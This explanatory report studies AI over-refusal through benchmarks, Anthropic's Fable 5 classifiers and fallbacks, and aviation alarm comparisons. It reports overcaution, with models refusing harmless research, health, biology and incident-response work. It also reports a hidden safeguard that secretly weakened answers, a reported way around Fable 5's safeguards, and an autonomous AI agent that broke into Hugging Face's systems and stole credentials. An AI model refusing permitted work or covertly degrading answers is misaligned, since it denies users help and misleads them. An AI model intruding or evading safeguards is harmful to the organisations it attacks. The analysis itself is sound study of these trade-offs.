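The 95% mark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only 15 prompts. Repeating a prompt five times provides little evidence of how the model would handle a different one. At 95% confidence, even a model that refused all 15 could miss up to about 18% of similar prompts.

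In a chain of tasks, a single refusal can stop all the work. A model that refuses 3% of harmless steps at random completes 86% of five-step projects, while one that refuses 33% completes about 13%. Real refusals cluster by task, so some projects would run every time and others would never run. Weidener and colleagues cite another protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task.

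Models over-refused less on another biology benchmark. BioTIER, by Marshall (2026) and eight co-authors, sorts biological knowledge by how much it could contribute to a catastrophe, so that developers can block only the most dangerous part. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. The models that were best at refusing dangerous questions did somewhat worse on harmless ones, mostly on questions closely related to dangerous knowledge.

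The two benchmarks' results agree more closely than their headline findings suggest. In RefusalBench, 13 of the original 19 models refused no more than 6% of the harmless prompts, but 11 of those 13 also refused fewer than 95% of the openly harmful ones.

### Health questions

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied OR-Bench's method to health. They collected 2,306 dangerous prompts on topics such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation, and had a language model rewrite them into 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless. Seven models built to detect harmful content then classified each rewritten prompt, and the researchers kept the 31,920 that at least four models labelled harmless.

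In a test of 30 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 81% of the 1,000 hardest harmless prompts, GPT-5 67%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused only 0.1%, but it also refused fewer dangerous prompts than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models.

The way the researchers chose the hard prompts inflates these rates. They took prompts that at least ten of the 30 models had refused, so the average refusal rate, which was 42%, had to be at least 33%.

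Some of the prompts labelled harmless may also not be harmless. A prompt could stay in the benchmark even if three of the seven detectors classified it as harmful, and the human reviewers checked a sample of the original dangerous prompts, not the rewritten ones. Fifteen models refused a prompt requesting a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". This appears to mean altering the colours in skin images to support a false story about pigmented cells, so refusing seems sensible. But 21 models refused a jargon-heavy question about how a breathing specialist's claims influence public understanding of climate, an ordinary academic topic.

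### What a weighted score assumes

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index. It combines adapted versions of OR-Bench, FORTRESS and two other public tests with a new test of common tricks for getting around refusals. The score is a weighted mean of the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

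Under this weighting, answering a harmful request counts as worse than refusing a harmless one. That is reasonable for this index, which covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that serve no legitimate purpose. Artificial Analysis left out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. The same weighting would be harder to defend for RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, many of which a medical researcher might send.

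The weights also favour refusal far more than they appear to, because they apply to percentages rather than to numbers of requests. Suppose the index were a weighted average that counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones, and that one request in 10,000 was harmful. Refusing one more percentage point of the harmful requests would then offset refusing two more points of the harmless ones. In a million requests, that is one harmful request against about 20,000 harmless ones. Under Youden's J, which weights the two percentages equally, refusing one more harmful request would still offset refusing about 10,000 more harmless ones.

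The actual trade-off is less extreme, because the harmless requests that models refuse mostly resemble dangerous ones, and such requests are a small share of what people ask. Even 20,000 needless refusals might be justified if they stopped one biological attack, but not if they stopped only one rude poem. A company choosing a model would need to estimate how often its own staff ask borderline questions, because no index measures this.

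### Does refusing more harm require refusing more harmless work?

If a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays the same, making it refuse more harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones, just as a more sensitive collision warning raises more false alarms. A developer can avoid this only by making the model better at telling them apart.

OR-Bench's correlation of 0.878 is the main evidence that models have mostly differed in how readily they refuse. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of requests to gain or shift power, interprets the pattern this way and treats the overall refusal rate as a trait of each model. SecureBio's results also support this interpretation.

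But the correlation doesn't always hold. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot and found no relationship between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones (a rank correlation of −0.10). Models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Perhaps harmful and harmless instructions are easier to tell apart when they concern a robot's actions around a patient than when they concern a toxin.

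RefusalBench also shows that some refusals of harmless requests bring no measured safety benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more dual-use prompts than Kimi K2.6 but 59 percentage points fewer harmless ones. Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.7 on all the dangerous prompts in the test but refused 43 percentage points fewer harmless ones. Grok and Gemini refused nearly all openly harmful requests and still answered about 96% of harmless ones.

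No model refused all the dual-use prompts while answering nearly all the harmless ones. Grok came closest, but it still answered about one in six dual-use prompts in full.

### Training models to give safe partial answers

*OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can often help without giving the dangerous part of an answer. In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completion, a training method built on this idea. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model learns to answer harmless requests directly, give general guidance without operational detail on dual-use ones, and refuse clearly harmful ones while suggesting a constructive alternative.

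During training, the reward for an answer is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks a dual-use question. A full answer with dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. OpenAI found that this method made models safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful.

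On the health benchmark, GPT-5 refused 67% of the hard prompts, compared with 48% for the older GPT-4.1, even though OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion. These figures probably understate what the method achieves, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. An answer that declined one part of a request and helped with the rest could count as a refusal. When they had another model judge the content, GPT-5 also had a high rate of partial or full answers.

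Later methods change other parts of the training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tackles the unequal penalties by averaging two scores for harmless prompts, one for helpfulness and one from a second model, which pushes against refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the training examples. A typical refusal states that the model won't help and gives a reason, and the study compares training on the statement, the reason or both. A model that learns the reasons instead of a stock phrase might rely less on alarming words when deciding whether to refuse.

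*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for making an existing model safer and reports a small increase in over-refusal. On 913 hard OR-Bench prompts, the original Mistral-7B refused about 12 (1.33%) and the safer version about 17 (1.86%). The researchers identified refusals by looking for standard opening phrases, so they could have missed answers that avoided the question in other ways. The result is encouraging, but Mistral-7B is a small model that refused almost nothing to begin with.

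### How often real users meet refusals

Benchmarks contain the requests that models are most likely to get wrong, so they can't show how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles RefusalBench's harmless prompts and a model refuses a third of those. The average user would then get such a refusal once in 3,000 requests, while a protein designer who sends only requests of this kind would get one in every three. Over-refusal is therefore likely to be a minor problem for most people and a serious one for a few professions, including some that work on defences against disease.

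Most benchmarks also test only a single request, whereas a real user can rephrase the question or explain its purpose. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied how users and mental health professionals experience refusals in conversations about mental health. It counts an answer that redirects the conversation to another topic as a refusal, because it doesn't meet the person's expectations. By that definition, some safe completions would also be refusals, and the difference may matter little to a person in distress.

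Zhang and colleagues warn that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources of health information. This is plausible, but they tested models rather than users. Changing to another chatbot takes seconds. A biologist who switched to avoid refusals might choose DeepSeek V3.2, which refused none of RefusalBench's harmless prompts and only one of 75 openly harmful requests. If many users made that choice, strict refusals would push them towards models with almost no protection.

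AI companies could use their own records to measure how refusals affect use. They could track how many conversations end right after a refusal, how often users rephrase and succeed, and whether users who are refused several times come back less often. They would also need people to review a sample of the refused requests to separate harmless ones from harmful ones, since a drop in use among attackers would be a success.

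## Claude Fable 5's safety margin and the Hugging Face break-in

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the model's new safeguards had interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions in early data from everyday use. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests, but it wanted to release the model quickly. Five weeks later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in when commercial AI models blocked its requests. Its staff finished the investigation with a model they could run on their own machines.

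### Classifiers, fallbacks and the safety margin

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and stop the main model from responding when they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor).

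When a request is flagged, Anthropic passes it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and the user sees a notice. This fallback leaves the user worse off only to the extent that the older model's answer is worse. A pupil who asks about natural selection loses almost nothing, but the fallback is of little use to a chemist whose problem only the newest model can solve.

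Falling back to an older model hurts users less than refusing them, so it can be justified at a lower risk of harm. In the earlier example, a model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, and the older model gives an attacker nothing useful, the cut-off drops to about 0.1%. But a single cut-off for everyone ignores that the chemist loses more than the pupil.

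Anthropic also deliberately blocks a zone of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifiers, a benefit that a count of false alarms doesn't measure. A small breach usually lets through only harmless requests.

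For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
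| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

The June classifiers were much less selective for biology and chemistry, and Fable 5 fell back for most requests in those fields. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They outperformed models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

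### What an average of 5% hides

The 5% figure is an average over all users, most of whom rarely ask about viruses or software exploits. Suppose 40 out of every 1,000 sessions involve biology or security work, and 38 of those trigger a fallback. If 10 of the other 960 also do, the average is 4.8%, but people doing biology or security work would get a fallback in 95% of their sessions and everyone else in about 1%.

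Counting sessions also hides how the chance of a fallback rises with session length. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, the chance of at least one fallback is about 5% in a session of 50 requests and 63% in an automated job of 1,000. In practice, triggers cluster by subject, so many long jobs would finish without any. But Anthropic promotes Fable 5 for long, complex tasks, which give the classifiers the most chances to trigger.

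An anonymous early test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how uneven the blocking was. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
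| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

With 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance. Even so, a classifier that blocks every school biology question, including one about giraffes and natural selection, is reacting to the subject rather than the danger. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so falling back to it would have inconvenienced these users little. But the test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer. One such error can stop an entire project that uses several AI agents.

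The classifier probably targeted practical work rather than textbook knowledge, which would explain the zero for computer security. Security professionals did trigger it, and SC Media noted public reports that it blocked harmless security tasks.

### The safeguard users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the systems that train them. Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* for Fable 5, its technical report on the model, that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on these requests and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days.

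Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Users who see every block can find the boundary by changing a request until it passes, so a developer who expects this will block a wider range of requests around the dangerous ones. Hiding the blocks makes the boundary harder to find, so Anthropic could aim the hidden safeguard more narrowly and expected very few false positives.

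A hidden safeguard may interrupt fewer harmless requests, but each mistake does the user more harm. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best and build on it. They have no reason to rephrase the question, complain or try another model. Outsiders also can't check the claim that false positives are rare. And once people know such a safeguard exists, anyone who gets a poor answer may wonder whether it was deliberately weakened.

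Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began using visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8, as it does for biology and cybersecurity. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions entirely.

### Stricter for coding, looser for biology

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says a retrained classifier now blocks that method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

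The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the behaviour the classifier targeted was routine defensive work that many weaker models could also do. So the change probably added little direct protection, though it may have helped persuade the government to lift the controls.

Some users thought the extra fallbacks meant the model had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes users insisting in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside tester then found that the model hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

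In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

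The change mostly helped healthcare professionals and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A protein designer might have noticed little difference, even though biology fallbacks fell by 85% overall.

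The 85% figure doesn't show whether the update reduced protection. Protection would be unchanged if the classifier only became better at recognising harmless questions, but weaker if Anthropic also accepted more risk in doubtful cases. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but that doesn't establish how many it misses.

Anthropic defends the broad June classifier by arguing that waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The August result supports this defence for everyday questions, which users could get answered again after about two months.

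### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives. A better classifier makes fewer of these even if the company deliberately blocks more borderline requests. Users get a weaker answer from either kind of block.

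Anthropic also changed what it intended to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. To test the effect on harmless work, the company collected real security-related sessions and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5.

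The model itself almost never refuses harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests of sensitive but acceptable questions, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API, the interface for programmers. In the Claude app, it refused 0.34%, compared with 0.59% for Fable 5. These tests ran without the classifiers, so they don't measure fallbacks. A customer who saw only these numbers would badly underestimate how often Fable interrupts security work.

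Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because the two differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and paddo attributes the difference to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on the test's science version and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the two tests contain different tasks, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards have become more precise.

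Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Fable has improved but the security fallback hasn't changed since June, so users probably see a larger drop in quality on flagged security requests than they did at launch. Programmers who use the API also have to set up the fallback themselves.

### Locked out during a break-in

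Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July. Over a weekend, the system spread through several internal clusters, stole credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the system had altered any public models or datasets.

Staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They began with leading commercial models, which run on the providers' computers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

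The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running it on their own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers, so this isn't necessarily evidence against Fable 5. But Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign uses that its classifiers should allow. If one of Anthropic's models was involved, the block was a mistake by the company's own standard. The mistake is hard to avoid, because an attack log contains the same commands as the attack itself.

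The lockout seems to have done Hugging Face little harm, since it had the machines and expertise to run a large model itself. A smaller company under attack might have neither. Hugging Face advises others to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also passed its feedback to the providers.

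This was disuse in the sense that Hugging Face replaced a protected system with an unprotected one for this task. The switch put nobody at risk because the company was defending itself. But if many security teams follow its advice, providers will see fewer examples of legitimate incident response, which they need to teach their classifiers what to allow.

### Did refusals drive users to open models?

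Hugging Face's case is good evidence of cause because of the order of events: its staff tried hosted models, met the blocks and then switched. But it is one company and one task. It doesn't show that customers moved their everyday work to open models, or that those who did were tired of refusals. Several other things changed in the same months:

| Date in 2026 | Change in safeguards | Change in price, access or data rules |
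|---|---|---|
| 9 June | New classifiers with a wide margin | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens; Anthropic keeps all data for 30 days |
| 12 June | – | Export controls; access suspended for everyone |
| 1 July | Stricter classifier for coding | Access restored; most subscribers need extra credits after 7 July |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | – |
| 1 September | Fewer false positives on security work | – |
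| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Price cut to $8 and $40 |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge.)

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. It has no provider's classifier and no charge per token, although the hardware costs money. Users keep their data on their own machines, and no provider can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. The sudden loss of Fable 5 on 12 June may have given companies outside the United States a stronger reason to switch than the fallbacks did. The 30-day rule alone could have ruled out Fable 5 for businesses whose contracts forbid suppliers to keep their data.

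Anthropic's usage records from August could help separate these causes. Biology fallbacks fell sharply that month, while prices and data rules stayed the same. If fallbacks had been driving people away, use of Fable 5 for health and biology questions should have risen afterwards relative to its use for security work. A small rise would be hard to interpret, because some former users wouldn't have heard about the change, but a large one would be strong evidence that fallbacks had driven people away.

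### Catastrophic misuse and other tools

Anthropic's main defence is that a needless fallback frustrates a user, while misuse could be catastrophic for people who never chose to use the model. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Even a small chance of that could outweigh the frustration of many interrupted biology questions.

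Tests of later models support part of this argument. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without it they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saves experts a lot of time, but the exercise doesn't show that it can help them produce a working result.

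Critics reply that determined attackers have other ways to get what they want. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, told SC Media that the safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thinks they usefully slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with time, resources and motivation. Hugging Face says that safeguards hindered the defenders during its own break-in, while no usage policy restrained the attacker. It doesn't know whether the intruder ran on an open model or on a hosted one with its safeguards defeated.

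The critics are most convincing about easy tasks. An attacker doesn't need Fable to read a log or find a simple bug, so blocking these requests mostly hurts defenders. For the hardest tasks, the safeguards block help that attackers can't readily get elsewhere. Anthropic reports that in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never obtained a complete working exploit from it alone.

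This is a reason to keep the safety margin narrow around common defensive work and wide around rare, advanced capabilities. Anthropic has moved in that direction by allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Open-weight models will probably gain some of the capabilities Anthropic still blocks, and it will then need to move the boundary again.

### Verified access

The request alone doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker. In RefusalBench, describing the user as a credentialed researcher barely changed Claude's refusals, and anyone could type such a claim. A verification programme instead checks people or organisations in advance and then relaxes the safeguards for them.

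Anthropic started with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the project grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. That still left out most of the world's security teams. Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI, too, gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity.

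Biologists got a standard way to apply for Mythos before security teams did. In June Anthropic promised access for some biomedical researchers within weeks. By 1 September its Life Sciences Verification Program was giving approved users Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. The equivalent Cyber Verification Program did not yet include Mythos, so Anthropic recommended the less capable Opus 5 to security professionals whose work Fable blocked. By November, when Fable 5.2 launched, organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both as "recently expanded". Security teams outside Glasswing had therefore waited between three and five months for a standard way to apply.

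How well the programmes work depends on how many applicants Anthropic approves, how long they wait, and whether small laboratories and independent researchers can qualify. Verification also creates a new target, because an attacker who steals an approved account gets its looser safeguards. Such a theft is plausible, since the intruder at Hugging Face stole other kinds of credentials.

A team that applies for verification only after a break-in may also get its approval too late. Hugging Face needed its analysis within hours. Security teams that want to use a hosted model in an emergency will have to get verified beforehand and check that the model accepts real attack logs.

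## Aircraft terrain and collision warnings

In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, switched off most of a terrain warning at Guam because it raised too many false alarms. Two and a half years later, an airliner hit a hill that the warning would have covered. Engineers working for the FAA have since tried to eliminate unnecessary alarms from airliners' collision warning system by assigning an explicit penalty to every alert.

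### The inhibited warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, and the captain descended too early. The plane hit high ground about three nautical miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

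The minimum safe altitude warning runs on the controllers' radar computer, not in the cockpit. It compares each aircraft's reported and predicted altitudes with a map of the terrain. If either is too low, the computer alerts a controller, who radios the crew. Landing aircraft have to fly close to the ground, so near a runway the software instead alerts when an aircraft drops below an imaginary slope set a little under the normal descent path.

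The Guam system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. To reduce false warnings, the local control centre proposed software that suppressed every alert within 54 miles, and the FAA's regional office approved it. The system could then give alerts only in a ring one mile wide, far out at sea, which was less than 4% of the original area. The FAA described the change as temporary but could not later explain the specific reasons for it. In July 1995 its inspectors recorded the change as "informational", which required no follow-up, and their April 1997 report did not mention it.

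After the crash, investigators ran a simulation with the original settings and found that the alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the hill. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) includes the board's conclusion that the "intentional inhibition of that system contributed to the flight 801 accident". The board named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause, and the captain's fatigue and poor training as contributing factors.

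The warning would probably have saved the plane, but three people would have had to act in turn within about a minute. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it to the tower, and he missed a silent alert that a second radar system displayed six seconds before impact. An audible alarm would have been harder to miss. The captain also did not react to an automatic altitude callout 12 seconds before impact, when the plane could probably have climbed over the hill with about 450 feet to spare.

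Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored full coverage with adjusted settings. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, far fewer than one intensive care bed at UCSF produced. The FAA could probably have made similar adjustments years earlier instead of suppressing nearly every alarm.

### How TCAS II decides to alert

Large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which warns pilots directly about other aircraft. By the early 1970s, manufacturers had built collision warning systems that worked in staged encounters. But according to an FAA booklet on TCAS II, the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

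About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio query to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It then assumes that both aircraft will carry on as they are. Dividing the distance between them by their closing speed gives the time until they are closest, and a similar division gives the time until they reach the same altitude. If both times fall below a threshold, TCAS alerts the pilots. A traffic alert tells them to look for the other aircraft, and a later resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend, level off or avoid changing altitude. The thresholds grow with altitude:

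| Own altitude | Traffic alert | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above the ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 s | 15 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

Two aircraft on slowly converging paths could get dangerously close without crossing a time threshold, so TCAS also uses fixed distances. At most altitudes below 20,000 feet, it treats a vertical gap of less than 600 feet as too small, even if the gap isn't shrinking.

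These rules trigger many alerts about safe traffic. Suppose an airliner at about 30,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS doesn't take the planned level-off into account. When the aircraft are 1,750 feet apart vertically, it calculates that they will be at the same altitude in 35 seconds. If they are also close enough horizontally, it can issue an advisory even though the climbing aircraft is still 750 feet below the altitude where it will level off. TCAS can delay the other aircraft's advisory by up to five seconds in case the climb stops, but that isn't always long enough.

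The FAA makes pilots adapt to the alarm by advising them to climb or descend no faster than 1,500 feet a minute within 2,000 feet of their assigned altitude. At that rate, the aircraft would reach the 35-second point when they were 875 feet apart, and they never get that close.

In other cases the fixed distances cause the problem. Air traffic rules let an aircraft flying visually pass 500 feet above or below one flying on instruments, which is inside TCAS's 600-foot limit. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that such encounters caused 51% of the advisories in more than four years of US records. Another 15% came from airport traffic patterns, 12% from approaches to parallel runways and 6% from aircraft 1,000 feet apart. So more than 80% of advisories occurred in normal operations, and most of these were nuisance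 alarms.

Needless advisories are hard to avoid because mid-air collisions are so rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the risk for jet airliners at about one collision per 100 million flight hours. Even one needless advisory per 10,000 flight hours would mean 10,000 needless advisories for every collision.

Pilots sometimes ignore the advisories. The FAA found that most cases of "no response" involved pilots who could see the other aircraft or were making visual approaches to parallel runways, two situations in which nuisance alarms are common. Ignoring an advisory may be reasonable in these situations, but pilots have also misidentified the other aircraft or lost sight of it. The FAA reports that better training and software have greatly reduced the problem.

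TCAS still prevents far more near-collisions than it causes. The FAA's safety studies found that it reduces their number by more than 90%. But it relies on a single prediction of how the aircraft will fly, which is a weakness when a pilot does something else. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. The other crew obeyed TCAS and also descended, and the software did not reverse its instructions. A later version can reverse them in more situations.

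### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its developers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer work out the best advice, instead of writing rules for when to alert.

First, they built a probabilistic model that divides encounters into as many as 10 million states, based on factors such as the aircraft's relative altitude, their climb rates and the time left. For each state and possible advisory, the model gives the probabilities of what happens next. It allows for pilots who respond quickly, slowly or differently from what the system expects.

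Next, they assigned a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An alert got a small penalty, with extra penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

A method called dynamic programming then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty. It starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards, because the penalty for waiting depends on what the system would do next.

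Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at nearly the same altitude, and the system can alert now or in five seconds. In this made-up example, a collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 10:

- If the system alerts now, a 0.01% chance of collision remains. The expected cost is 10 + 1 = 11.
- If it waits, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no alert. Otherwise it alerts late, leaving a 0.3% chance of collision, at a cost of 10 + 30 = 40. The expected cost of waiting is a tenth of that, or 4.

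So the system waits. If the penalty for an alert were only 1 point, the total penalty would be 2 points for alerting now and 3.1 for waiting, so the system would alert at once. It waits only when the penalty for an alert is above about 2.2 points.

Waiting avoids nine alerts in ten but triples the chance of collision, from 0.01% to 0.03%. The trade-off remains, but the designers have to state it. With a penalty of 10 points per alert, they treat one collision as equal to 1,000 alerts. Unlike a chance constraint, these penalties don't cap the risk, so the designers also have to measure the remaining risk and adjust the penalties.

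The real table has a similar delay when aircraft are at almost the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting shows which aircraft will end up higher, so it prevents wrong instructions as well as unnecessary ones.

The finished table takes up about 300 megabytes, and a desktop computer could calculate it in about 10 minutes. In flight, the system looks up advice once a second. Because the sensors are imprecise, it represents the situation as a set of possible positions and speeds, each weighted by its likelihood. It then chooses the advice with the lowest weighted average penalty.

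### What the simulations found

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early version with TCAS. A later paper, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, gives results after 15 months of tuning:

| Compared with TCAS | 2012 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | 47% lower | 59% lower |
| All advisories | 40% fewer | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both) |
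| Advisories for aircraft 500 ft apart | 56% fewer | 67% fewer |
| Advisories on parallel approaches | Over a third more | Assigned to a separate version |

All these figures come from simulation. To estimate collision risk, the researchers generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar records. In the 2013 tests, there were 3.6% as many near-collisions with TCAS as with neither system, and 1.5% as many with ACAS X. These totals include near-collisions that the systems caused, which made up nearly half of TCAS's total.

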